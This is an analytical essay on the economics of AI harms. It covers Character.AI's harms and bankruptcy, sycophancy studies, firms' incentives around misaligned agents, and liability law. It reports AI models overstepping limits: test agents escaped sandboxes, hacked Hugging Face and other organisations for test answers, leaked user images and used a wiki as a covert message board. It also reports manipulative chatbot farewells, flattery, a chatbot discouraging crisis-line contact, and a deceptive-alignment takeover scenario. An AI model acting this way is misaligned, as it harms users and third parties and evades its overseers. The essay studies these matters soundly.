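The app grew quickly, as Liu (2026) recounts in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"). By March 2023 the characters had received more than 2 billion messages, half of them in the previous month, and investors valued the company at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology and rehire the founders. The remaining company later reported more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the app.

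Anyone could chat for free, and a subscription cost $9.99 a month, according to the research firm Sacra. In mid-2025 the company added advertising, which gave it another reason to keep people talking.

### The deaths and the ban on minors

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in the first lawsuit of its kind. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots "to keep children like him endlessly engaged". Other families also sued. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several of the cases, including those over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

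Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Cause is hard to establish, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The evidence of how the product behaved is better. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that shortly after Garcia sued, reporters at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide on the platform, which admitted children from the age of 13. When the reporters told one of these characters that they wanted human help, it discouraged them from contacting a crisis line.

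In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators. This was its biggest safety change, and it came 21 months after Sewell's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Customer pressure does not seem to have caused the change, since the ban excluded teenagers who wanted to stay.

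### What brought the company down

The best evidence is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who became chief executive from the company's proposed financial adviser. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, gives its figures for revenue and losses. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats its figures for costs, which the news site 404 Media first reported. The costs below are monthly averages for January to August 2026:

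| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | 2.8 |
| Advertising, August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Computing | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits | 2.5 |
| Operating loss, as of August 2026 | 8–9 |

The company's revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, which was less than it spent on computing alone. Computing and staff together cost about $4.2 million more than that revenue, which accounts for roughly half of the monthly loss. The other half came from legal fees, marketing and all other expenses.

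According to the declaration, about 12 million people used the app each month, for an average of 120 minutes a day. The company therefore earned about 44 cents a month from each user and spent about 58 cents on computing. Two hours a day is about 60 hours a month, so the company earned less than a cent per hour of conversation. The heavy use that had attracted the investors also made the app expensive to run.

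Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company also blamed its legal costs, but that the filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without them. Adams says the lawsuits frightened investors, which may have done more damage than the legal costs. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. Character.AI had halved its computing costs since 2024 while its revenue grew, so with patient investors it might have lasted long enough to break even.

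Falling use is harder to assess. The drop from 20 million monthly users to 12 million fits the argument about buyers, but the company had also shut minors out of its main feature, and the two figures may not count users in the same way. Monthly subscription revenue, meanwhile, rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, the period in which the deaths became public, so the company did not lose its paying customers as a group. Adams attributes the increase to marketing, among other things.

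Some competitors had better finances. According to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, Chai reached about $40 million a year in revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by running smaller, cheaper models, and Replika earned more per user. There is no sign that users moved to either app because it was safer.

High running costs were probably the main cause of the bankruptcy, and the lawsuits made it harder to find anyone to pay those costs. Neither is a case of users rejecting a harmful product.

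### A new owner for the same product

Character.AI said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running. In mid-November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. A judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

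Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which in 2025 had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, is paying another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

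Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). Under the terms Smirks and Pangs signed in November, the chats would transfer without further consent from users (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The chats belonged to more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. Forty-two attorneys general then moved to block the sale.

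The announced terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The company says adults' chats are moving only so that people can keep their characters and conversation histories. Excluding minors gives the states part of what they wanted, but the data of a child who signed up with a false birth date may well be transferred with the adults' data.

If the court approves the sale, the product will outlast the company that made it. Investors who valued the company at $1 billion saw its assets sell for a little over $52 million, and that loss may make others more careful about funding companion apps. However, a buyer who knew the app's history won it with a bid more than three times the opening one. The new owner also takes over a service that costs more to run than it earns. It can use cheaper models, charge more or sell more advertising without making the conversations safer.

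### Why users may stay with a product that hurts them

Someone who leaves a companion chatbot gives up a character they have talked with for months, and may feel they are abandoning a friend. The people most attached to the chatbot find it hardest to leave, and it can also hurt them most.

The company can't simply remove the dangerous part, because the qualities people like in a companion can also harm them. Its patience, agreeableness and availability at any hour can keep a lonely person away from other people or encourage a despairing person's thoughts. Cigarette makers had the same difficulty with nicotine. The harm also tends to stay private until somebody sues, and many users are children, who are poor judges of this kind of risk. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of harm from people's interaction with AI, including delusions, rose in 2025.

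Some companies make it harder to leave even a single conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In tests on 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, but a company that judges its product by time spent would still count it as an improvement.

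### Flattery that users prefer

General-purpose chatbots can also harm users by pleasing them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting someone's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in its account of the mistake that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the new model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

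The withdrawal is a good example of the market making a product safer, since OpenAI corrected the model within days in response to public ridicule, without a regulator's involvement. This worked because the flattery was ridiculous enough for people to share. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. Some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

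Myra Cheng and colleagues tested people's preferences in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants read answers about an imagined dispute in one experiment, and in the other they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not.

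People who talked to the flattering model about a conflict of their own were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described the flattering model as fair or objective.

A preference of 13% is modest, and the experiment measured what people said they would do after one conversation. But a company that trains on millions of ratings can pick up a much smaller preference. The harm is an internality, because users misjudge how the advice affects them. Some of it also falls on a third party, the friend or partner who never gets an apology.

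### Users who say it helps

Many people say that companion chatbots help them, and some of them may be right. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it missed people who had stopped using the app. Still, if even a few of the 30 were right, that is a very large benefit to weigh against the deaths.

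In experiments, companion chatbots have also relieved loneliness in the short term. Contrary Research quotes six studies, also led by Julian De Freitas, in which companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one of them, the benefit persisted over a week of daily use.

Longer trials are less encouraging. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the two groups' social lives did not differ significantly. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

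Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial for the argument about buyers. They randomly assigned about 3,500 people to models they had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but their attachment grew and they became keener to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health.

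People can evidently want a product more while enjoying it less, which is another reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit. But these trials mostly studied adults for a month or less, and an average can fail to show both the people a chatbot rescues and the people it harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

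## AI agents that misbehave: how much of the harm falls on the firm using them

People who talk to companion chatbots mostly put themselves at risk, but a firm that uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, also puts others at risk. The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer or user did not intend. If it does bad work, the firm loses money, but a customer or a stranger may also be harmed. How much firms will do to prevent this out of self-interest depends mainly on how much of the harm falls on them.

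### The bad employee and the overused antibiotic

Two commenters argued about this beneath an online essay that doubted AI would take over the world. One agreed that firms would do too little about misalignment if nearly all the harm fell on other people, as it does with burning fossil fuels. But the commenter guessed that a misaligned AI is more like a bad employee, shoddy accounting, or secret shortcuts on an engineering project. These can seriously damage the firm, and companies spend money to prevent them even when it hurts their short-term results.

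Researchers had already seen early alignment problems, such as AI systems that scored highly on a task without achieving its purpose. The commenter expected businesses to respond once such problems cost them money, and thought they would have plenty of time to do so between the first laboratory examples and any attempt by AI to take over the world, unless AI improved extremely quickly.

The other commenter expected society to bear the most important costs, because developers may find it much easier to make an AI system look aligned than to make it aligned. Researchers call the worrying case deceptive alignment: the system behaves well in training while keeping other aims. The commenter imagined how this might play out:

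1. Some AI systems do the equivalent of fiddling the accounts, and everyone agrees that safety is very important.
2. Developers penalise the bad behaviour they can see, and the systems stop showing it.
3. A few people object that the systems may only have learned to hide the problem, but hardly anyone listens. Governments require every developer to use the same training.
4. Known failures become rarer. When one does occur, people blame a technique that still needs improvement.
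5. AI systems gradually come to control enough of the economy to cause a catastrophe, and then they cause one.

Each business in this story acts competently in its own interest. It stops its AI from committing fraud, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether the AI might turn against everyone years later. The commenter compared this with the overuse of antibiotics, which helps the patient being treated but harms everyone else.

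The commenter admitted that the scenario depends on misalignment being easier to hide than to fix. If the cheapest way to stop an AI from cheating its owner also makes it trustworthy in general, the owner's self-interest protects everyone else. The comparison with employees also has a weak point, because an employer who hires an accountant relies on references, professional exams and the criminal law, none of which the employer had to create. A dishonest AI, unlike a dishonest accountant, could also be copied into ten thousand other firms overnight.

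### Why people who dread extinction might deploy dangerous AI

Both commenters were discussing firms that may not understand the danger. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that understanding it may not be enough, because people can sincerely want humanity to survive and still choose to use an AI system that they think endangers it.

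In her first example, someone who needs a lawyer can pay $100 for an AI or $10,000 for a human. The client believes the AI has bad motives and that humanity is slowly losing power as money flows to systems like it. But one client's fee makes very little difference to that loss of power, and the human lawyer costs $9,900 more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million such choices together add 10 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, so each adds one in a billion. If the client values her own life at $10 million, the expected harm to her from hiring the AI is one cent. At the same value per life, the expected harm to the other 8 billion people is $80 million. She could care a great deal about those people and still hire the AI, because the human lawyer is worth the extra money only if she values humanity's survival at $9.9 trillion or more.

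In Grace's second example, a developer has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They believe models will threaten humanity's existence at some size, but they put the chance that this is the dangerous one at only 1%. They value humanity's future a lot, though not ten times as much as their career. Even if they did, removing a 1% risk to it would be worth only a tenth of their career to them. Calling off the project would probably set their career back by more than that, so they deploy the model.

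People have even less reason to be cautious if they think others would deploy the system anyway. They may then help deploy an AI that they would have banned if the decision had been theirs alone. The benefits may also begin at once, decades before the harm. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that aggressively mines coal. It could serve a coal company well for years before it had enough resources and control to do wider damage.

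A common reply is that extinction would kill AI developers along with everyone else. One forum commenter argued from this that fully rational and informed developers might have no reason to race each other. The commenter did not think AI was unusual in harming outsiders, and saw the main problem as ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what widespread AI will do over several decades. Ignorance calls for research into how AI is likely to develop, whereas a tax on AI development makes sense if developers are ignoring known harm to others.

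The reply identifies a real difference between AI and pollution. A factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but nobody can move away from human extinction, so a developer who was sure that a model would kill everyone would not release it. Self-preservation is a much weaker safeguard when extinction is less certain. In another forum discussion, a commenter said that a purely selfish person might well accept a 10% chance of dying in return for a 90% chance of enormous wealth and control over the future. That person would be considering only their own death, but the gamble also threatens about 8 billion other people, most of whom would get little of the wealth. Far more of the harm falls on others than on the person taking the risk, which is also why users' caution is such a poor limit in the adoption model.

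Rivalry further weakens the motive of self-preservation, because a developer who stops saves nobody, including themselves, if a competitor is going to build the dangerous system anyway. Developers' ignorance of the risks and the fact that others bear the harm can also make each other worse. If ten developers disagree about how risky a new kind of model is, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release it first, and everyone else is exposed to the harm if that estimate is too low.

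### What two economic models predict

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday AI accidents. The model has one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers.

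When the chatbot gives bad advice or insults someone, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. Accidents become rarer as safety training increases, with diminishing returns, so a firm's cost of serving one customer is

a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the total amount of safety training, b measures how expensive it is to have too little of it, and β measures how fast the accidents decline. Each firm adds to the provider's work until N reaches

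(β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is the profit the firm loses when its costs rise by one unit. If the provider has already done that much training, the firms add none.

Competition can give a firm more reason to make its AI safe. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does. By Tsoy's formulas, with β set to 1, four firms with fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) aim for 73% more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profits. With a similarity of 0.5, they aim for 41% more. But having more competitors doesn't always make AI safer, because each firm then sells less and has less to gain from training.

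The provider is more likely to spend too little. It pays the full cost of its safety work, which benefits every customer, but receives only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose it gets half the gain from each subscription, its customers also do some training, and the measure of how well its training carries over to their tasks is 0.5. It then does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. Together, the customers would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates separately.

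For ordinary mistakes, this supports the comparison with a bad employee. However, Tsoy assumes that the firm using the AI pays for its accidents, which is what the two commenters disagreed about. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A hidden fault that caused no accidents for ten years would not affect anyone's costs until then.

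Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, does include harm to outsiders. The model has a single firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it from intruders. More capable AI is more useful, but firms tend to give it access to more data and more systems, so an intruder who takes it over can do more damage. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

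In this formula α is how widely the firm uses AI, d is its security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well prepared the firm is to use it, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the value of the AI's work, less the growing trouble of fitting it into the business. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a breach, and the expression after it is the damage. Where security spending is worthwhile at all, the firm does best by choosing

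α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A firm that has a lot to lose from a breach may use AI less as the AI becomes more capable. In Choi's illustration for health care, use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and then slowly recovers. (The figures are index values.) The hospital holds back voluntarily because it would suffer from a breach, as the argument about bad employees predicts.

A breach also harms customers, business partners and sometimes essential services. Let e be the outsiders' loss for every dollar the firm loses. A regulator who could limit the use of AI but could not control security spending would then choose

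α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ)

or no AI at all if this is negative. Choi compares four industries with the same AI:

| Industry | Outsiders' loss per dollar the firm loses | AI use if breaches cost nothing | AI use the firm chooses | AI use best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
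| Health care | $1.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bank uses less than half the AI it otherwise would, but still about seven times as much as is best for society. An observer could easily mistake its restraint for sufficient care. The relative cost of breaches in each industry comes from IBM's figures, but the losses to outsiders are only illustrative, so the table doesn't show how much AI a real bank or hospital should use.

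Firms can reduce the problem by giving AI access only to what each task requires, but many don't. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers already treat AI as warily as they would an untrustworthy employee. The firm in Choi's model also has no rivals, and Choi notes that competition might lead real firms to adopt advanced AI even when they would be better off without it.

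### Agents that broke into other organisations

In 2026 several developers discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. The AI platform Hugging Face believed for five days in July that it was under criminal attack, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. Then OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and the models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They had also used accounts on four other services.

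More cases came out over the next two months. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site. In September, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a secret message board, and that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

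After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment, Claude had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

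In all of these cases, the developer used the agents itself, and most of the known victims had nothing to do with the tests. The people whose images leaked were OpenAI's customers, but they had signed up for a chatbot and had no say in how the company tested its agents. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the harm such tests do to third parties "a classic externality".

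Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its login credentials, hire outside investigators and report the attack to the police. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't tell the victim from the attacker, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences. He didn't sue, and by late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request. The $100 million was for future defences, so it isn't an estimate of the damage.

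The hack also cost OpenAI money. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that by early August the company had used 3 million hours of computer-chip time investigating the hack, worth between $4 million and $15 million. If that time came out of its existing research budget, OpenAI gave up some research. It said it was slowing research to improve security, and by late September it had paused training. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay less for a company they didn't trust.

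These consequences are substantial, and they make the case more like that of a bad employee than a simple comparison with pollution would suggest. But they came after the harm, and they depended on somebody finding out. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing, since it could probably have kept quiet without losing any customers, and a less honest firm in its position would have had a strong incentive to do so.

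The developers had also neglected fairly basic precautions. Delangue told Forlini he was not sure why a leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' logs. Anthropic admits it could have found its problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. Both companies tightened their controls afterwards. Firms evidently learn from such accidents, as Garfinkel would expect, but self-interest had not made two of the most safety-conscious buyers of computer security careful enough in advance.

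Some security researchers blame human error rather than the AI, because OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test environment properly. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The cause affects what the developers need to fix, but it matters much less for who bears the harm, since Hugging Face would have faced the same repairs either way.

### Are developers curing the problem or hiding it?

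If the antibiotic comparison is right, developers will reduce the misbehaviour that people notice, while misbehaviour that is harder to notice will persist or grow.

Anthropic's three incidents offer some hope that newer models behave better, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The oldest model continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. The second noted that its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic plans more training to correct the second model's behaviour. This could make future models safer or only teach them to avoid one recognisable mistake, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

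The commenter who made the antibiotic comparison also doubted that a blatant failure would change much. The commenter thought that even if an AI killed people in a failed attempt to take over the world, there might be only a few days of headlines, and developers would then fix the specific things that went wrong without addressing the underlying problem.

The response to the much smaller incidents of 2026 went further than that. OpenAI reported the software flaw that its models had used to get online, but it also said it needed to strengthen the models' alignment and arranged for two outside research groups to assess their behavior. Still, most of the concrete changes OpenAI and Anthropic described were to the test environments, such as stricter controls and closer monitoring. These changes make another break-in less likely even if the models have not become more trustworthy, so a year without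 a break-in would not show that the models had improved.

Paying customers may never see this kind of behaviour. Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards they put on released models, to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Blocking such actions protects customers and anyone their agents might otherwise attack, but the model may be just as likely to attempt them.

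Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI also reported no signs of a hidden aim, and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The models behaved more like overzealous employees than treacherous ones. A firm can catch an overzealous agent by reading its logs, but an agent hiding its aims would presumably try to keep them out of the logs.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that developers could remove many visible faults from AI systems without learning whether the systems are hiding dangerous aims. This is the most important part of the antibiotic argument. The evidence doesn't establish that AI systems are hiding such aims.

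### Nielsen's case against most alignment research

Because firms will pay for well-behaved AI, the market supplies some safety. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that this kind of safety, which includes much alignment research, brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI easier to sell. He is concerned about artificial superintelligence, AI that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and also act in the physical world.

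His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and this training made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

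Alignment would still be worthwhile if it made superintelligence safe. Nielsen doubts that it can, because he thinks the fundamental danger is the power such systems provide, whoever or whatever controls them. A model that refuses to help a terrorist protects people only as long as the terrorist can't get one that will. Militaries and criminals can adapt the same training methods to their own purposes. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars so that it would help much more with dangerous biology.

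Nielsen therefore advises people who care about safety to avoid almost all work the market already pays for. He would rather they work on governance, on a pause or slowdown, or on defences outside the AI companies. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He calls this a very strong statement and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

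Many readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align AI, which would leave superintelligent systems uncontrolled. He answers that alignment is necessary but is only part of the goal. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who does nothing else will not reach the Olympics. This answers the misreading but leaves open how much alignment work is enough, and misjudging that could be fatal.

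Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague, raised the harder objection that if one superintelligent system came to dominate the world, its aims would decide everyone's future, so aligning it would be the goal after all. Nielsen replies that the market would probably still supply plenty of alignment work, and that such work has probably made a dominant system likely to arrive sooner. He also concedes that the work may have made such a system less likely to arise at all, and calls the issue very complicated.

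Other sceptics expect institutions to adapt, as they did with the ozone layer. Nielsen agrees that solving problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for AI in the short term, but he fears that superintelligence will improve too quickly for governments to keep up. His example of polite chatbots does not show whether they will, and he may also overstate how much alignment research sped up AI. Companies stood to make a lot of money from a polite chatbot, so they would probably have found another way to make one, perhaps a year or two later.

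Nielsen's argument also treats alignment research as more uniform than it is. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult them and an agent that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for research on detecting hidden misalignment in a model that behaves well, because they cannot see the difference and most of the benefit would go to other people. If the antibiotic comparison is right, the market will supply too little of this research, which under Nielsen's own rule would be a reason to do it. A reliable test for hidden misalignment would also make powerful AI easier to sell, but unlike training a model to be polite, it could give a developer or a government a reason to halt development.

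## Making developers pay: liability, insurance and regulation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face repaired the damage itself and then had to ask OpenAI for help. A developer that knew it would have to pay for such damage would have more reason to prevent it. Governments can give developers that reason through the courts, compulsory insurance, taxes, or rules about what they may release.

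### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American courts apply this test too narrowly to deal with AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. With AI, a court would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether anyone should release a model that nobody fully understands. If a criminal got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, the victims would probably get nothing from the developer, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

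Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities endanger others even when done carefully. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to withhold a model when no known precaution is good enough, which negligence law rarely does.

Weil doesn't expect this to slow useful AI much. If a product does more good than harm, he argues, customers will pay a price that covers the damages. But that is true only if the developer can charge for most of the good its product does. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns nothing from, say, a medical discovery that others copy may hold back products that would do more good than harm.

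*Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, in The ALI Adviser, raises a different objection. Many people already have insurance against injury, so strict liability would make them pay for similar cover again through higher prices. This could leave them worse off unless the rule made products much safer. The objection is weaker for third parties, who don't pay the higher price unless they also buy the product.

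AI agents make carelessness harder to prove. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. The user gave a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. Under strict liability, the owners of the material would not have to show that anyone should have foreseen the copying, but a court would still have to decide who pays.

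### Damage larger than the firm

Even strict liability gives a firm no financial reason to care about damage beyond what it can pay. Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how people and firms behave in this position. For example, an uninsured AI developer worth $400 billion might run a 1% risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage.

| | For society | For the developer |
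|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| Value of halving the risk | $25 billion | $2 billion |
| Value of limiting the damage to $1 trillion | $40 billion | $0 |

The developer would spend at most $2 billion to halve the risk. It would spend nothing to limit the damage to $1 trillion, because it would go bankrupt either way. Shavell (2005) adds that judgment-proof parties, which cannot fully pay for the harm they cause, engage in harmful activities too often. If the risky project earned this developer $10 billion, then on average it would make a net gain of $6 billion while society would lose $40 billion.

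Negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose a developer faces $4 billion in expected payments for accidents, and a $3 billion precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would not take the precaution, because it would save only $2 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the court requires owes nothing after an accident, so it would spend the $3 billion to avoid the full $4 billion.

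Negligence liability works only if a court can say which precaution the developer should have taken. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replied that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still cause a catastrophe. Negligence therefore suits dangers that developers know how to prevent, while strict liability suits the rest, as long as the developer can pay.

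### Charging for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for large risks before the worst happens. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, which the company didn't want, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more cautious system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil would have the court award compensation for the injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe that the case revealed.

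The extra payment depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for each $5 trillion catastrophe, a court could add about $5 billion to the damages in each case. Developers would then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which is the aim stated in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. If there are only 10 near misses, the court would have to add $500 billion in each case, which is more than the developer in the example is worth.

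A developer could also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the extra damages to depend heavily on how much preventing that type of small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Researchers cannot yet provide the evidence courts would need to judge this. The proposal is weakest against an AI system that hides its aims, because such a system might cause no near misses. The commenter who compared AI safety training to the overuse of antibiotics was worried about this danger.

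Lawsuits can't address some other harms either. Nobody has a right to sue because AI has filled an election campaign with false stories. A developer that publishes its methods may push its competitors to release products hastily, but it won't have to pay for their accidents. Weil accepts these limits and suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research, which benefits every developer no matter who pays for it. He still disagrees with three scholars who see lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability deals most directly with the central problem.

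### Whether the toolmaker should pay

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks it is usually a mistake to blame the developer. If someone emails a blackmail threat, the company that made the computer isn't held liable. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that governments should treat AI models the same way. He wants them to regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and make the people responsible for those uses directly liable.

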